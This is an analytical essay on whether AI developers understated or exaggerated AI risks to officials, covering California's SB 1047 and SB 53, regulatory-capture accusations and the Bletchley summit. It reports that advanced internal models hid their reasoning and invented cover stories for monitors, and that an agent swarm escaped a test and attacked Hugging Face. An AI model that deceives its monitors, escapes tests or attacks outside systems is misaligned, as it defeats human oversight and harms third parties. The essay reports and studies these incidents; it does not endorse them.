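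LAist reported that Google claimed the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". This claim concerned California's economy and gave lawmakers no information about danger. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* and *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a newsletter on California politics, quote Meta's letter. The letters from OpenAI (2024) and Anthropic (2024) are public in full, as is a second letter that Anthropic (2024) sent after legislators amended the bill.

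| Developer | What it told officials about danger | What it told them about the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, June 2024 | It shared the goal of developing the most capable models safely. | No benchmarks existed for the tests, and developers would be liable for misuse they could not prevent. |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | Chemical, biological and nuclear risks had national security implications. | Federal agencies should handle those risks, and a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers away. |
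| Anthropic, July 2024 | There was a "strong likelihood" that AI would be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future. | The state might enforce the wrong safety practices, because the field was so new. |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. | The benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. |

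None of these companies said the danger was small. OpenAI raised weapons risks mainly to argue that Washington should deal with them. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI's preference for federal rules also looks less principled given that, nine months later, Altman told the Senate that a heavy-handed federal approval process would be disastrous. But OpenAI had already published a framework for assessing catastrophic risks from its models, and its letter didn't contradict that framework. Wiener could tell from the letter that OpenAI took such risks seriously, but not how likely it thought they were.

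Meta's claim about benchmarks was harder to reconcile with its competitors' practices. Anthropic told the Assembly that it had already applied its own testing policy to two product launches and found the burden reasonable. Meta still had a point, because one company's tests are not an agreed standard, and Anthropic admitted that using its policy for the first time had revealed many ambiguities.

Anthropic gave officials the most alarming account of the risks, but it also asked them to weaken several provisions of the bill that would have kept them informed. It wanted developers to have 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, and to publish a redacted safety plan instead of filing documents with the new agency. It also wanted the whistleblower section to cover only false statements about a company's safety plan and failures to follow it. The bill would then not have protected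 an employee who reported that a model seemed dangerous if the company was following its plan. Anthropic argued that broader protection could lead to leaks of trade secrets or disrupt companies over matters that had little to do with catastrophe.

Opposing a rule and withholding evidence are hard to separate here, because a company has no need to hide information the law doesn't require it to disclose. But Anthropic wanted the state to be able to punish developers for lying about their safety plans. In August, Amodei warned Governor Gavin Newsom that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety tests, and that lawmakers had no way to check the results. It would be odd for a company to volunteer this if it was trying to keep officials uninformed.

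Some opponents described the bill inaccurately. The startup incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener disputed this. According to LAist, the claim came from a provision that made it perjury to lie to the state about how a company had designed or tested a model. The letter could have misled lawmakers about the bill, but it would not have made them less worried about AI.

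### The governor's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California should not regulate national security risks from AI. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on better evidence.

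Newsom was also thinking about the state's economy. Near the start of the message, he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and at a conference that May he had warned that overregulation could put the state in "a perilous position". The companies' lobbying may well have made him more worried about losing them, but the message shows little sign that anyone had persuaded him the danger was small.

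He had heard from people in the industry who disagreed with their employers' lobbyists. Earlier in September, at least 113 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had written to him in support of the bill, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. He had also heard from members of Congress who opposed it, including Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had set out her objections in an August letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Two weeks later, OpenAI quoted her on the risk that companies would leave California. Because companies and officials cited each other, it is hard to tell who persuaded whom.

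### Who called the danger remote?

The clearest statements that catastrophe was far-fetched came from people close to the developers. In August 2024 the trade group Chamber of Progress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 and accused legislators of "passing laws based on science fiction fantasies" (*SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, 2024). Its policy director compared the bill to Blade Runner and The Terminator. The group's funders have included Google, whose DeepMind laboratory had published a framework that spring for testing whether its models were becoming dangerous. A company can benefit when a trade group makes a claim the company would be embarrassed to make itself, but there is no evidence that Google approved this one. Other business groups were more careful. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that efforts to promote AI safety were critically important,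 but also asked him to veto the bill.

According to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, lobbyists for the investor Marc Andreessen went further and told officials that researchers had "resolved" interpretability, the problem of working out why a model behaves as it does. If that were true, an inspector could look inside a model for dangerous tendencies before anyone used it, and officials would have much less to fear. Researchers still have not solved the problem. The claim is a good example of playing down risk, provided that some official believed it, but Andreessen's firm does not train leading models itself.

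Meta's Yann LeCun was the most prominent person at a large developer to call fears of catastrophe premature. He argued this publicly and seems to have believed it, so even if he was wrong, he was not telling officials that the risk was lower than he thought.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

Anthropic and Meta both told California that safety testing was too new for detailed rules. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use this claim to steer governments towards voluntary standards. The paper focuses on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Companies base promises on these tests. For example, a company might promise to add certain safeguards before releasing a model if tests show that it can help someone make a biological weapon.

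Yew and Judge think the argument is self-reinforcing. Companies make their voluntary promises seem sufficient by presenting their tests as rigorous, but they also tell legislators that the science of testing is young, which makes binding rules seem premature. Everyone can then agree that more research is needed. The companies pay for some of that research, and it makes the tests look more rigorous.

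Companies have said both that tests for AI risks are too unreliable to write into law and that they are reassuring. OpenAI told officials in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent". In 2025 it said it was investing in tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning tests that would rarely raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The tests may have improved in between, but officials should not find a test very reassuring if it is too unreliable to write into law.

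Yew and Judge are less convincing about Anthropic. They quote Amodei's comment that the youth of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". But he made that comment while listing the benefits of a binding law, in the August 2024 letter that told Newsom those benefits probably outweighed the costs. Anthropic's July letter would have been better evidence, because in it the company used the same point to oppose enforcement before harm occurs.

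Yew and Judge mention one public body that seems to have trusted a safety technique too much. The European Parliament's archive unit wrote that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to check its answers against written principles, "ensures" that the AI follows them. No training method can guarantee that. But the archive unit does not make AI policy, and Yew and Judge give no similar example from officials who do. They also don't measure whether technical claims changed anyone's estimate of danger, and they accept that the techniques may work.

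Their argument is stronger as a criticism of who checks the companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, similarly criticizes voluntary commitments, under which companies decide what safety means, test themselves against their own standards and interpret the results. Government testers only partly fix this. Yew and Judge note that Britain's institute often does not publish its findings or say whether a company acted on them. Officials in such a system might be as worried as the evidence warrants and still have no power to act.

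### Unreleased models in 2026

The best evidence that people inside the companies were more worried than people outside came in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said those models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees at more than one company said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were.

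OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said that it might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies that Mills prints, neither company disputed what the employees said about the models.

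This would be the example critics are looking for if executives had been telling officials that these same models were under control, but Mills does not report what either company told any government about them. In public, the companies were not reassuring. Anthropic's head of alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Altman was promoting a proposal for industry-wide limits. Employees' fears are also not the same as a company's own estimate of the risk, especially when the employees disagree with each other.

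Still, an official would need the results to learn that a particular model had resisted control in a test last month. A general warning about the speed of AI progress would not include that information, and governments might never see the results if the company kept the model for internal use.

### Did any developer give officials less than its own estimate?

Developers have published a lot of bad news about their own products. In 2025 California's working group on AI policy warned of growing evidence that models could help novices with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It relied partly on the companies' "own reporting", which showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories", according to a press release from the California State Senate. Some companies also asked for laws that would make them disclose more, and Anthropic supported SB 53, the bill that California passed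 a year after the veto. Companies may be holding back worse results, but a company that wanted officials to think AI was harmless would be unlikely to publish these.

None of these episodes shows a developer giving officials a lower estimate of a danger than its own. The 2023 demonstration in Brussels comes closest, but OpenAI had already published the weakness it apparently left out. This is only limited evidence that developers were honest, because Perrigo could examine OpenAI's lobbying only after the Commission released notes it was required to disclose, and there are few such records of private meetings in Washington. The released documents also don't show how likely any company privately thought a catastrophe was.

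Developers' opposition to particular rules is much better documented, and it may have indirectly left officials less alarmed, because they would have learned more under some of those rules. Kokotajlo's allegation about India shows how this can happen. If he is right, officials were overconfident in OpenAI's safety procedures for about two years without anyone having to lie to them.

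## Were warnings of danger a bid for rules that favour the largest companies?

Some critics think the largest developers wanted regulation all along, provided that it hurt their competitors more than themselves. On this view, their warnings to officials were a kind of lobbying. The argument has four steps:

1. A large developer warns officials that AI is dangerous.
2. Officials respond with safety rules that are expensive to follow.
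3. Small rivals cannot afford to comply, so they leave the market or never enter it.
4. The large developer keeps its customers and can charge them more.

The third step depends on what kind of cost the rules impose. Suppose a compulsory safety test costs $5 million, whoever built the model. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of a startup that takes in $10 million. If the cost rises in proportion to what a company spends on training, it is the same share of training spending for both, and the argument fails. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a blog post, attributes to Scott Alexander an estimate that safety regulations add at most 1–2% to training costs. Even if that is right for the largest models, a fixed cost could be a much larger share of the cost of training a small one.

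A company can exploit a true warning as easily as a false one. If a developer wanted to hurt its rivals, officials should have looked hard at the rules it suggested, but its motive would not show that they were too alarmed.

### From licences to "fear-mongering"

Within weeks of Altman's May 2023 proposal to license powerful models, critics said that large AI companies were seeking rules that would favour them. In an essay that June, Marc Andreessen compared executives who asked for AI rules to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. He said they wanted a government-approved cartel that would protect them from startups and open-source competitors. Yann LeCun made a similar accusation to the Financial Times in October. Both men had a stake in the debate, since Andreessen's firm invests in startups and LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving its models away. Altman had asked senators to treat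 small companies and open-source projects more lightly, but an agency that began by licensing only the most powerful models could have extended its rules to others later.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had described AI on X as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

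Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had supported a state law only because Congress was slow. He compared the law to labels on food and medicine, and said simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone.

Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense. This answers the concern well for startups that build products on Anthropic's models, but it doesn't cover startups that train competing models. He also said that the state law in question, California's SB 53, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and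 that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

### What SB 53 asked of small companies

SB 53 is a good test because Sacks and Anthropic were arguing about it. If Anthropic had wanted to use the law against small rivals, we would expect it to have pressed for a version that covered them. We would also expect other large developers to have supported the bill, since they would have shared the benefit, and small companies to have faced heavy costs.

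The law applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. On rough assumptions (a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour), that takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs around $140 million. Most startups never use close to that much computing power. Startups that do cross the threshold have lighter duties than their larger rivals, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the final analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

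| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Has not trained a model above the computing threshold | None |
| Above the threshold, with revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a short report on each new model, report serious safety incidents, make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers |
| Above the threshold, with revenue over $500 million | All of those, plus publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks of internal use |

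Amodei was slightly wrong to say that the law exempts companies below $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that all developers above the computing threshold have to publish the short report. But the report only has to include the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A company that can spend $140 million on computing can afford to prepare such a report. The fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to the large developers.

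Legislators also added the revenue threshold and then raised it, which favoured small companies. The bill had no threshold until July 2025, when the same committee recommended one of $100 million in its analysis, to avoid overburdening startups. By September it had risen to $500 million, one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. The opponents also won the removal of compulsory independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

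Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it", and The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had tried to pressure the law's supporters with legal threats. Most large developers do not seem to have seen the bill as favouring them. Its other supporters included labour unions, the University of California, many AI safety groups and a few small AI companies, such as Elicit.

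The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, made the clearest request to put more of the burden on small companies. They opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They told the committee that the bill should focus on how risky a model is, not on the size of its developer, and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. Their proposal would have made smaller developers follow the stricter rules. They may not have been seeking an advantage either, because the expert group Governor Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047 also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

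Sacks was probably also wrong about Anthropic's responsibility for the law. Anthropic had some influence on the text if it proposed the exemption, and KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* suggested that its support might help persuade Newsom to sign. But three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and the state Senate had already passed it 37–0 when Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September.

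Anthropic did have something to gain. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and several other leading developers already followed, and that without it, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The law stopped large rivals from saving money that way, which gave Anthropic a commercial advantage over companies such as Meta and xAI, but not over startups. The public also benefits if the practices make AI safer.

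Small companies may do worse later, because computing gets cheaper every year and a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will gradually cover more developers. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By 2026 Anthropic was asking for much more than disclosure. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside testing of every model above a computing threshold. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

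This was close to Altman's 2023 licensing proposal and fits the critics' argument better than SB 53 does. Delay is a fixed cost, which hurts small companies most. A developer with several products can keep selling the others while it waits for a test result, but one with a single model has nothing to sell. A power to block releases could also keep free, open models off the market, which are among Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

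Sacks repeated his accusation in August, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei responded to Baker on X, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. In the argument that followed, Sacks wrote that a regulatory agency for AI would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, accepted that large companies usually find it easier to comply with safety rules, but pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them heavily. Opening a restaurant costs far less than $140 million, though, which weakens the comparison a little.

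In mid-September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every leading company, limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture because it supported regulation, and more people soon made the same accusation.

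*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a conservative column in The Alpena News, compared AI companies to the airlines that captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. The Patriot Post, which ran the same column in 2026, highlighted its demand that the companies "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

The leading companies could profit from a cartel without bankrupting any startups. If they agreed to improve their models more slowly, they could spend less on competing, charge more, and keep their places in the market. Of all the accusations, this one is closest to what Amodei asked for, since he had written that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. But a slowdown by a few companies would also let everyone else catch up. To profit for long, they would have to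 bind Chinese developers as well, which Amodei admitted might be very hard.

The antimonopoly writer Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argued that executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic" just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. He described an industry that was probably unprofitable, with OpenAI cutting its prices and Chinese developers offering cheaper models. These pressures give executives a motive, but his account of the panic starts with Jacob Coxon, who seems ill-suited to serve their interests because he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Around the time Amodei's essay appeared, Altman also said that OpenAI would be ill-advised to sell shares then, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten people into buying them.

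Ahmadzai (2026) made a left-wing version of this argument in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, writing that talk of AI "going rogue" lets companies blame the machine for their own failures. Companies could, for instance, blame the Hugging Face attack on a cunning model rather than a badly designed test. This is a fair warning about language, but officials who heard such a story might well conclude that the company needed closer supervision.

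The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, examined what the companies stood to gain, drawing on experts, analysts and former government evaluators. They thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety testing. The report suggested that the coming midterm elections and stock market listings might explain the timing, and added that the companies could present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause is the better answer because it required a sacrifice. Most of these gains would come from a good reputation, which a company can want without wanting to destroy its smaller competitors.

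### Alexander's rebuttal

In October, Alexander called all such stories "clearly false" and gave three reasons. The first was that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority. He also pointed to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI who now campaign about its dangers.

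This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are equally worried, because Alexander gives no matching survey of company staff. Hinton isn't a complete outsider either, as he left Google only in 2023. Stoller quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at 10%. That is in the same range as the survey results, although the survey question had no ten-year limit.

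Alexander also argued that the executives said the same things before they had companies to protect. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race between AI developers and hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent one. Hedley told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money.

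The evidence of sincerity is weaker for Altman. Before co-founding OpenAI, he wrote the remark about superhuman machine intelligence that Blumenthal read to him in 2023, so he did not make up the fear to sell a product. But he said little about the danger to the Senate in 2025, when the committee's chairman was hostile to regulation, and returned to it in 2026. He may have sincerely believed in the danger and still chosen when to mention it.

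Alexander also argued that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic has lost goodwill because of the warnings. Baker complained in August that Amodei was turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to data centres, and Sacks was already hostile. An official who believes a company's products are dangerous may also restrict that company first. But customers kept buying, and Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $65 billion by August 2026. Someone may also have tried such a plan even if it was foolish.

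### Can a sincere warning be self-serving?

Alexander's evidence does not rule out one form of the argument. The political scientist Karpf, author of *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), believes Amodei means what he says about danger but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

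A company can push for rules that favour it without being dishonest. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, and that their own company is the most careful, will naturally believe that everyone should have to follow that company's practices. They may never notice that the rule also helps them. Amodei wrote in September that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. That explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic also had much less of a lead to protect in 2023, and an official cannot tell from his essay which reason mattered more.

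Karpf's criticism of the embedded evaluators is more practical. He expects them to earn far less than the engineers beside them and eventually to apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank. But he goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked in June for a government power to block releases, and in September for governments to require evaluators at other companies.

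Motives are hard to establish, so officials can learn more from proposals that go against the interests of the company making them. Amodei made two in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposed a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter safety rules in most areas, and he wrote that obeying safety laws should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes both passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with them but judged that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it goes against the company's interests. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to give up protection from lawsuits. But different rules in every state would be harder for small companies to follow, so Amodei's position on state laws is more ambiguous.

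None of this satisfied the critics. On 3 December, The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) again asked who would benefit most from the rules Amodei wanted.

Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture may have influenced officials more than any attempt at capture did. He was advising the president when he first made it, and colleagues who dismissed Anthropic's warnings because they trusted him may have been less alarmed than the evidence warranted, even if he was right about Anthropic's motives.

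## Did talk of human extinction draw officials away from present harms?

David Sacks feared that warnings of catastrophe would make officials regulate AI too much, while some researchers who study present harms feared that officials would regulate the wrong things. An official distracted by the warnings could have a reasonable view of the risk of extinction and still neglect someone who lost a job or a loan because of faulty software.

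The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender made this complaint early. In March 2023 Max Tegmark's think tank, the Future of Life Institute, published its letter calling for a pause in AI development. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They said the letter ignored exploited workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

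That statement criticised an advocacy group, but Bender also blamed the companies. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, she and Alex Hanna, a researcher at the institute Gebru founded, accused corporate labs of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They thought the real dangers included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and management software that cheats workers of wages.

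At least one AI developer has used the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of more futuristic predictions. So a company might distract officials with talk of extinction, but it might also use present harms as a reason to ignore warnings about future models.

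Talk of extinction could draw officials away from present harms in several ways:

- It could take up their time. A committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't spend the same afternoon on facial recognition.
- It could take money. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, Computer Weekly reported, and some of that might have gone to regulators who handle discrimination complaints.
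- It could decide who gets invited. A meeting about losing control of AI needs the people who build it, and may have no room for trade unions.
- It could produce rules that apply only to future models and do nothing about a hiring program that is already rejecting people unfairly.

### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence on attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

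Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another read five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

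Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. Extinction headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

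If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The last column shows whether the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Experiment | Question about immediate harms | Scale | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
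| 1 | Is AI capable of causing them? | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| 2 | How likely are they? | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| 2 | How big would the impact be? | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| 3 | Is AI capable of causing them? | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| 3 | Is AI capable of causing them? | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| 3 | How likely are they? | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| 3 | How big would the impact be? | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the argument predicts, though only one is statistically significant. The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact, did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

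The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which the text describes as mixed on immediate harms. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

### Why officials might react differently

Someone filling in a survey can rate both kinds of danger nine out of ten, but officials have to choose what to work on. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, eight of them on present harms. Extinction then gets into the news, and the members start worrying about it while remaining just as worried about discrimination. They might move three of the eight hearings to extinction. Their answers to a survey like this one would show no drop in concern about present harms, despite the lost hearings.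 Alternatively, the committee might hold fifteen hearings on AI by taking time from farming or trade, and present harms could then get more hearings than before.

Officials also hear warnings many times, often in person and from people they know, while these participants read five headlines. Researchers can test officials directly, as Schiff and Schiff did with state legislators, but nobody seems to have done this with warnings of extinction.

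### What Biden's executive order covered

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. The order is a good place to check whether talk of extinction had drawn federal officials away from present harms.

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) mentions fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and lost work before it mentions national security. It sets out eight principles, on safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and global leadership. Only the principle on safety and security deals directly with possible catastrophes, and it also covers labelling AI-generated content.

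| Aim | Examples from the order |
|---|---|
| Reduce present harms | Label AI-generated content; set up a programme for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals; enforce consumer protection law against fraud and bias; have the Federal Trade Commission consider rules on fair competition |
| Prevent catastrophe | Make developers report safety tests of models that could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control |
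| Neither | Hire AI experts into government; make it easier for them to immigrate; pay for research |

*By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis by the Stanford University research institute HAI, counted 150 requirements in the order. Only 23 of them (15%) concerned safety testing, cybersecurity and infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and some of those 23 also dealt with ordinary hacking. Another 21 concerned hiring experts. Civil rights was also among the largest categories, so by this count the order did not neglect present harms.

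The deadlines are less favourable to present harms. The order set deadlines for 90% of the requirements in its safety section, compared with 64% for civil rights and 50% for both workers and privacy. Stanford HAI had found that agencies completed tasks in earlier AI orders considerably more often when the tasks had deadlines. But some of the difference reflects the type of work. An agency can finish a report on weapons by a set date, but it has to enforce civil rights law indefinitely.

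The order's main new duty on developers was also about future models. They had to report safety tests only for models above a computing threshold, initially 10^26 operations for most models, and no model on sale was known to have reached it. A company selling biased hiring software had no similar duty to report, although discrimination law still applied to it. Talk of extinction may explain this difference, but so may the limits of a president's powers. Biden could demand the reports under an existing law on defence production, while new rights for job applicants would have needed an act of Congress.

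It is also hard to say what the order would have contained if nobody had mentioned extinction. The administration had already published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, and much of the order's material on present harms continued earlier work. Without competition from concerns about extinction, the order might have done more about present harms, or Biden might not have signed such a large order at all.

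### Harris in London and the summit at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, as the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, Vice President Kamala Harris said in a speech at the US embassy in London that AI safety should cover the "full spectrum" of risk (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence. Then she described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and about the family of a man wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

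Harris had clearly heard the warnings of extinction, and she used the attention they had attracted to talk about present harms. She also announced that ten philanthropies had initially committed $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination. This is weak evidence against the idea that concern about extinction had taken all the funding, since the money was private and the philanthropies might have given more in other circumstances.

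The summit's agenda was much narrower. The programme in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed four roundtables on risk. Three were about misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, and loss of control over them. The fourth combined election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality.

In its introduction to the summit, the UK Government denied that it was minimising these wider harms and said that existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best places to deal with them. This is a sensible reason for one meeting to be narrow, provided that other meetings cover those harms. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, doubted that they did. The government had named the G7's Hiroshima process as one place where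 other harms were being addressed, but they thought that process also focused too much on catastrophe. They reviewed 167 papers on AI's risks and harms, which is good evidence that researchers had documented many present harms, but they did not measure how officials at either meeting divided their time.

The guest list is stronger evidence for the critics. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reported that more than 100 organisations and individuals had signed an open letter to Sunak calling the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The summit had room for only about 100 participants. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, was one of three civil society representatives at the table, according to the institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*.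 In her speech there, she said that officials could not give existing systems "a clean chit" while they looked to future ones (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, 2023).

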